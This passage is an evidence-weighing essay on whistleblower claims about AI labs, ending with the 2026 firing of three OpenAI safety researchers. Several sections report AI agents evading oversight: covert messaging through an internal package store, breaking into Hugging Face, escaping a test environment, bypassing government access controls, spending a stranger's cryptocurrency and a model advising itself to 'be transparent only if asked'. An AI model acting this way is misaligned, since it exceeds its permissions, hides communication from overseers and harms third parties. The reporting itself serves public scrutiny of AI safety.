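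In recorded testimony that the jury saw at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go to the safety board. She said this was untrue. Hagey had already reported that Murati checked at the time with the company's top lawyer, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Murati ran a competing company by 2026, which is a reason for caution, but that cannot have affected what the lawyer wrote in 2023.

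Dario Amodei took more than 200 pages of notes at OpenAI, where he led safety work before leaving to co-found Anthropic. Tech Brew quotes one: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei also recorded a dispute about OpenAI's charter, which promised that the company would stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that was closer to building human-level AI safely. Preserving that clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival.

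Amodei left about three years before the board fired Altman, so he did not get his complaints from Murati. His notes are useful evidence that Altman's colleagues distrusted him long before anyone needed to justify firing him. They are weaker evidence that Altman lied, because a colleague can honestly mistake a change of mind for a lie. The claim about the Microsoft veto is much easier to verify because it depends on the wording of a contract.

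The evidence supports several specific claims that Altman gave people incomplete or false information, but it does not establish how often he did so or that he meant to deceive them. The claim that he misled colleagues is partly confirmed, while the claim of "a consistent pattern of lying" remains disputed.

### Why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner, who worked on Leike's team, and OpenAI agree on much of what happened before his dismissal in April 2024. He wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and shared it with board members. He also sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI called this a leak, but Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal.

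Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the company had told him he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure, and said it disagreed with his description of its security.

A month later the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives had told staff and the board, but not the public. The report makes Aschenbrenner's worry about security look reasonable, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI fired him, because a company can dismiss someone for a leak even if he was right about security.

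Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI fired him over his memo remains disputed. OpenAI could have fired him for the memo and used the leak as an excuse, or fired him for the leak and mentioned the memo only as an earlier example of poor judgement. Notes of the meeting could help, though they might record only the official reason. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund that profits from his reputation for foresight about AI, so he has gained something from being known as the man OpenAI fired for a warning.

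### Two claims about what a model was

Blake Lemoine is the best-known insider whose claim nearly everyone in the field rejected. He was a Google engineer whose job included testing whether LaMDA, a chatbot system, produced hateful speech. In June 2022, while on paid leave, he told the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. The company fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

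Lemoine published a conversation in which LaMDA's output described a fear of being switched off. He had assembled it from several sessions and edited his own questions. In one of them, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A program trained on vast amounts of human writing would probably give such answers to such questions whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript is little evidence either way.

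Strictly speaking, Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient can't be checked, because no accepted test for sentience exists. But his evidence was very weak, and he said his view rested on his religious beliefs. He seems to have been sincere, and he lost his job over the claim, but neither is evidence that it was true.

Elon Musk made a more testable claim in his first complaint against OpenAI, filed in February 2024. He alleged that GPT-4 was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4 fell far short of that definition. The research group METR later estimated that it could complete only about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five minutes.

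Musk's claim is therefore refuted, at least on OpenAI's definition. An evaluator could have discounted it because Musk had a great deal to gain from it. A better reason was that he had left five years before OpenAI released GPT-4, and former insiders have no special knowledge of what a company builds after they leave.

### Meta's benchmark scores

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models, and advertised one model's high rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Someone then claimed anonymously on a Chinese-language forum to have resigned from Meta because managers wanted to mix test questions into the training data, which would make the test scores meaningless. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, said this was simply untrue.

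Nobody has publicly shown that the writer ever worked at Meta, so this may not be a former insider's account. The charge about training data remains disputed, and no later evidence has supported it, so an evaluator has little reason to believe it.

But the LMArena score came from a special version of the model that Meta had tuned to please voters, and Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later ranked 32nd.

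Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's benchmark results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team and was raising money for a company based on a rival approach to AI, but LMArena's statement confirms what he said about the different models. Outsiders had discovered the substitution nine months before he spoke, so he mainly confirmed that people inside the company saw it the same way.

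### Complaints about culture at xAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 a former employee of xAI, Musk's AI company, told The Verge that safety there was "a dead org". Another said that Musk was trying to make its chatbot, Grok, more "unhinged". Musk publicly answered such criticism by saying that safety is everybody's job at his companies and does not need a separate department.

A month earlier, Grok had let users produce sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million of these images in 11 days. xAI then restricted the feature, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. This is strong evidence that xAI's safeguards were poor, but weaker evidence for the claim about the safety team, because a company can have many safety staff and ignore them. The scandal may also have influenced how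 the former employees described xAI. Their account is partly confirmed, but what they said about Musk's intentions is not.

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the same month, made a much gentler complaint. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen this in himself and in society as well as in the organisation.

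About two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. It dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, explaining that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Sharma's claim may well be true, but it can't be checked, because he didn't name a policy, a decision or a date. Almost any compromise would have fitted what he wrote, so someone who already believed him could easily read the policy change as confirmation.

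### Suchir Balaji on copyright

Some accusations combine a fact with a legal conclusion. In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left OpenAI that summer, argued that the company broke copyright law when it trained its models (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Balaji had helped collect training data, so he was well placed to know what went into it.

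OpenAI hardly disputed the factual part of Balaji's claim. It said that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use law allowed this. Balaji was an engineer with no special authority on that law, and judges have since disagreed about parts of the question in cases against other companies. The factual part of his claim is confirmed, but the legal part is disputed. Newspaper readers who heard only that a former employee had accused OpenAI of breaking the law could easily have assumed he was an expert on both the facts and the law.

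### David Robinson and OpenAI's incident reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic at the start of October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports that came with its major launches. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr says he oversaw the reports for 12 frontier launches and also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on managing dangerous capabilities. He probably knew as much as almost anyone about how OpenAI documented its safety work.

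Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the former employee's main charges. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with experience of making planes or reactors safe.

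OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was improving its security and monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

Much of the evidence for Robinson's account comes from OpenAI. The most serious failure was its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to 12 May. During a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents that were supposed to work alone were soon exchanging messages through the store, and they found a way to reach the internet through it.

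An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another board, and a few days later they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

People inside OpenAI saw a warning sign about six weeks before the attack, but it did not reach those who needed it. This failure supports Robinson's claim about culture better than the attack does, because even a careful organisation may suffer an unprecedented attack. Nuclear plants and airlines, however, have spent decades learning to pass on reports of small anomalies.

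OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new controls on 18 August. On 20 September another agent got out of its test environment by sending queries to a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again. Monitoring caught the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

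OpenAI also began to publish reports on smaller incidents after outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki page and used it as a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's statement that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". (Misalignment here means that a model does things its developers did not want.) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself. One of the first six reports describes a model that left notes advising its future self to "be transparent only if asked".

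By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. Another model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Most of the 19 dated from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public.

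### What the incidents confirm

These reports confirm that OpenAI's safeguards failed repeatedly and that the company often noticed late. They are good evidence because OpenAI had a strong incentive to play the failures down. But Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that OpenAI had already admitted, so his account is hardly independent evidence of them.

Robinson's claim that failures are growing is harder to assess. After July, OpenAI searched its old records and extended its monitoring to all its training and testing of this kind, so it would have found more incidents even if the rate had stayed the same. The company's study of one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack is better evidence. Severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common as that run went on, which fits his claim, but this is only one run.

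The evidence also supports OpenAI's answer. The company paused training twice, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests in the week Robinson's essay appeared. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company that suffers a failure, stops, repairs the fault and starts again is working by trial and error, as Robinson said. Robinson and OpenAI disagree about whether that is good enough, and the incident reports alone cannot settle it.

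Some readers attacked Robinson's motives. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. According to ifanr, one person on X wanted everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to reveal how many shares they hold and have sold. That rule would be reasonable and would help readers judge his sincerity, but it would not change what happened on 20 September.

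In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall describes Robinson as an outsider to Silicon Valley who joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers. Marshall found him unusually credible for that reason, but suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. Robinson may therefore still share too many of OpenAI's beliefs about how powerful its models are, which is the opposite of Wilson's worry.

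Robinson's account is partly confirmed. He was right that serious failures kept happening, and his judgement that the culture is broken is plausible. An evaluator could start testing that judgement by checking his remark about colleagues from aviation and nuclear power, since OpenAI knows whom it has hired.

### Which kinds of claim held up

The table separates the factual parts of these accounts from the judgements and motives that came with them.

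| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without the safety board's approval | Event | Confirmed |
| LeCun: Meta used different models for different benchmarks | Event | Confirmed |
| Balaji: OpenAI trained on copyrighted work | Event | Confirmed |
| Robinson: OpenAI's safeguards kept failing | Event | Confirmed |
| Leike: his team was short of computing power | Event | Partly confirmed |
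| Toner, Sutskever and Murati: Altman misled colleagues | Event | Partly confirmed |
| Anonymous post: Meta mixed test questions into training data | Event | Disputed |
| Former xAI staff: safety is "dead" there | Culture | Partly confirmed |
| Robinson: OpenAI's culture is broken | Culture | Partly confirmed |
| Leike: products came before safety | Culture | Disputed |
| Sharma: staff face pressure to set aside what matters | Culture | Uncheckable |
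| Aschenbrenner: OpenAI fired him over his security memo | Motive | Disputed |
| Balaji: the training was illegal | Legal conclusion | Disputed |
| Musk: GPT-4 was AGI | Nature of a model | Refuted |
| Lemoine: LaMDA was sentient | Nature of a model | Uncheckable |

Claims about events did best, and the only one with no real support came from someone who may never have worked at the company. This is roughly what one would expect if bias affects insiders' interpretations more than their reports of facts, but also if events are easier to confirm. An accurate judgement about culture might never be rated better than "partly confirmed".

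Whether a former insider stood to gain from a claim was a poor guide to whether it was true. LeCun and Murati had started competing companies, yet the evidence supports much of what they said. Lemoine had no obvious financial motive, but his account was the least credible. What each person could have known was a better guide. Musk had never worked with GPT-4, and Lemoine's job gave him no way to know whether a program has feelings.

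An evaluator cannot infer from these 15 verdicts how often former insiders are right. The cases probably became famous partly because the accusations were credible or were later supported by evidence. Journalists seldom return to accusations that were never substantiated, so those are harder to find. Companies could expose more false claims by releasing records, but they may prefer to leave an accusation standing rather than reveal their secrets.

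Confirming a witness's factual claim can also make the motive they allege seem better supported than it is. Microsoft admitted that it had tested an early GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, so Kokotajlo was right about the test and his critics were wrong. That does not establish why the staff went ahead without the review. They may have decided to evade the board, or they may have thought that a small trial did not need approval.

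## The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026: weighing an unresolved dispute

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether anyone had broken a rule, and OpenAI gave no details that would let an outsider decide. By contrast, Microsoft and its critics now agree that the test in India took place.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published its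 report in late August.

OpenAI's first statement accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites the Journal as reporting that some of it allegedly went to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

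On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each posted a shorter explanation on X. By the next day OpenAI had answered with a memo to staff and a public statement. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the statement's references to a "thorough investigation" and to violations of "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

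### What each side says happened

| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI in public, by 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | Korbak was doing his job and tried to follow rules that were still changing | Did not link the firings to METR |
| Material for other companies | Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | No details |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to end it, and later opened a sensitive email by accident | No details |
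| Leak to The Information | None of the three was the source | No public accusation |

OpenAI told Forlini that the misconduct included a number of violations, which could mean that each researcher committed several or that one committed most of them. The researchers' letter is much more specific, but its wording is firmer on some points than others.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood". Korbak could have made that effort and still broken a policy. They also said OpenAI was working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, which is plausible because nothing like the incident had happened before. OpenAI's phrase "clear policies" seems to contradict this, but both accounts could be right if the company had a clear general rule about confidential information and no settled rule about what an outside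 auditor could see.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. It was, but an employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share a file that he should have withheld.

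METR knows what Korbak sent it, so it could confirm or correct that part of his story, though it may not know what OpenAI had authorised him to send. METR needs AI companies' permission to examine their unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, but it may also feel some loyalty to a contact who lost his job.

Balesni's case concerns monitorability, or how well people can tell what an AI model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He was trying to get several companies to agree not to develop models that are harder to monitor this way. The three wrote that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people supported it. They did not write that anyone approved the material he sent, and senior people could have supported the aim without giving him permission to share a particular document. Balesni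 also had to judge which details were sensitive, and OpenAI may have judged differently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner defended himself in much the same way after OpenAI fired him in 2024. The resemblance fits two explanations. OpenAI may have a habit of using vague rules to get rid of safety researchers it finds difficult, or safety researchers may tend to think that less of their work is secret than their employer does.

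Wang's account is the easiest to check. She said that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and that IT failed to remove that access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and when she clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. If all this is true, there should be timestamped records of her request to IT, the click and her message to the executive. The letter does not give the dates or say what the email was about. OpenAI's mail records probably show how many of the executive's sensitive messages she opened.

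The alleged leak is different because the three flatly denied it. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model harder to monitor. The three wrote that they did not know who the source was and had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies could accept. That is a fair point, but a researcher who feared such a technique might also have wanted the public to know about it. Each can vouch only for their own conduct, so the joint denial depends partly on their trust in one another.

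They were less direct about a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them and that they believed it was "a mistaken assumption". They may have been careful because they did not know exactly what the rumour was, but an evaluator who could question them should ask for a yes or no answer.

### How well the letter fits Wilson's description

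Bryan Wilson expected people who turn against a group to excuse themselves and blame their former associates. The three researchers did excuse themselves in the letter, which presents each of them as conscientious and well-meaning and attributes whatever went wrong to unclear rules, shifting norms or the IT department.

They blamed their associates much less. They wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have belonged to the team and had "the utmost respect" for their former colleagues. They ended by repeating "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that staff posted in November 2023 when they wanted Sam Altman back. Wilson's pattern would not lead us to expect this, but like the witnesses before Lord Justice Ward, they lost little by giving credit to the other side. It may even have helped them, because they wanted colleagues to read the letter and the firing looks worse if OpenAI's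 old culture was good.

Their statements from before they were fired are better evidence that they did not reconstruct their views afterwards. Tech Times UK quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A day earlier, Balesni had put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. Wang, responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, had written about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. So they did not invent their worries to explain their dismissal, and Korbak had already praised the open culture he later mourned.

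These posts do not show that the three researchers describe their own conduct accurately. They have to explain why OpenAI fired them and had a security guard take Korbak's badge and walk him out, so any bias is likely to be strongest where they describe what they shared and whether they had permission. Unlike Wilson's apostates, they do not have to explain a change of heart, since OpenAI dismissed them and they still say they believe in its mission.

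### Why OpenAI might say so little

OpenAI has at least as much to protect. It was preparing a stock offering, and on 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Admitting a few weeks later that it had fired people for working closely with such evaluators would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI would probably have denied this whether or not it was true, so its denial is weak evidence.

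A reader can infer little from OpenAI's silence about the details. Companies seldom discuss why they fired someone, because the person might sue, and explaining exactly what the three are accused of mishandling could reveal it again. Concern for their privacy is a weaker excuse than usual, since Korbak and Wang have already published the charges they say OpenAI made against them.

OpenAI could publish the policy the researchers allegedly broke, and the date it took effect, without revealing secrets about its models. It could also show its evidence privately to the bodies that received the letter. But Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, so some of the people judging the evidence might also be witnesses.

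### Did they break the rules?

The competing statements hardly help settle whether any of the three researchers broke a written rule. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that at least one did. She thinks the three would publish such a defence 90% of the time if none of them had broken a rule, and 70% of the time if at least one had. She thinks OpenAI would issue its statement 90% of the time if there was no breach, and 95% of the time if there was one. After reading both statements, she should lower her probability only to 45%.

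But she might reasonably start higher than 0.50. Rules about confidential information tend to be broad, and people who deal with outsiders every week have many chances to break one. OpenAI also says it investigated before it acted, and it must have expected firing three safety researchers to look bad. It seems more likely than not that somebody broke a written rule. It is much less clear whether the breach was serious, because colleagues and managers may have ignored the same rule for years.

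To settle the dispute, she would need the policy in force on the day of each alleged breach, the records of what the researchers sent and opened, and their messages with their managers. OpenAI could hardly call sharing a document misconduct if Balesni's manager had seen it and told him to go ahead, but Balesni's claim of good faith would look much weaker if the manager had told him to wait.

### Was safety work the reason?

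According to ABC News, Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The joint letter includes a warning that OpenAI might use the firing as a pretext for ending its work with outside auditors, but no accusation that the company fired them for their safety work. No one has said that Balesni was present when OpenAI's leaders made the decision, so he is guessing at their motives.

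Korbak's account somewhat supports his side, since the reason he reports for his firing concerns his work on a safety investigation. But a manager might also cite "the way I communicated with METR" if Korbak had breached confidentiality. METR may have been the wrong recipient for a particular file even if OpenAI was glad to have it examine the incident.

All three had criticised AI development in public a few weeks before they were fired. The timing may look suspicious, but such criticism was not unusual on a safety team in September 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the petition for pacing, so if the company were firing people simply for holding such views, it would have had many more to fire. This argument is weaker against the narrower suspicion that OpenAI wanted to stop its researchers from working so closely with outsiders.

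OpenAI's next step fits neither side's account perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. So OpenAI did not use the firings to drop METR, which the three had feared it would do. It may have hesitated because they had raised the possibility in public.

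They had also feared that OpenAI would give auditors much more limited access, and they may have been partly right. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary safety accord technology companies had reached with the White House. But Altman had made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic, and he might have retreated from it even if Korbak had never spoken to METR.

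The best evidence of motive would be the messages the decision-makers exchanged before the firing. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated employees outside safety who mishandled similarly important information. If it only warned a product manager for something worse, Balesni's explanation would look much stronger. OpenAI could also have had two motives, firing the three for real breaches that it would have forgiven in less troublesome employees.

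A court could order the company to produce these records, but the researchers might struggle to get a case that far under California's SB 53. The law probably covers their jobs, but it does not protect reports to METR. Korbak would therefore need to show that he had raised a qualifying concern with someone inside OpenAI or with a public authority.

For now, an evaluator can treat retaliation as a serious possibility, but she should not report it as fact or assume that OpenAI's denial rules it out.

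### Are the remaining staff afraid to speak?

The firings could frighten staff whether or not they were fair. Employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot be sure they are not breaking it too. A cautious researcher might then stop calling METR even if OpenAI would not have objected to the calls.

About a week after they were fired, the three wrote that their former colleagues were afraid, presumably relying on what friends at the company had told them. Friends who contact a dismissed colleague are likely to be the most upset. Wang may also have added to the fear when she wrote that anyone who raised concerns could be next, "without being told why". The last part was an exaggeration, since she and Korbak had both reported the reasons OpenAI gave them.

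Some of OpenAI's staff kept talking, since Axios could still report their worries about the company's models in late November. But people who speak to a reporter in confidence can still be afraid to do what Korbak did in September and speak under their own names.

An outside body could survey the staff anonymously. OpenAI could also count how many concerns they filed internally, and how often they contacted outside safety groups, in the months before and after 1 October. A fall in both counts would be good evidence of fear, unless the company had also tightened its rules. Until someone collects such figures, an evaluator may reasonably believe that some of the safety staff became more guarded, because people usually do when a company abruptly fires their colleagues without explanation. But she has no basis for saying how many did, or whether any of them kept quiet about a danger.
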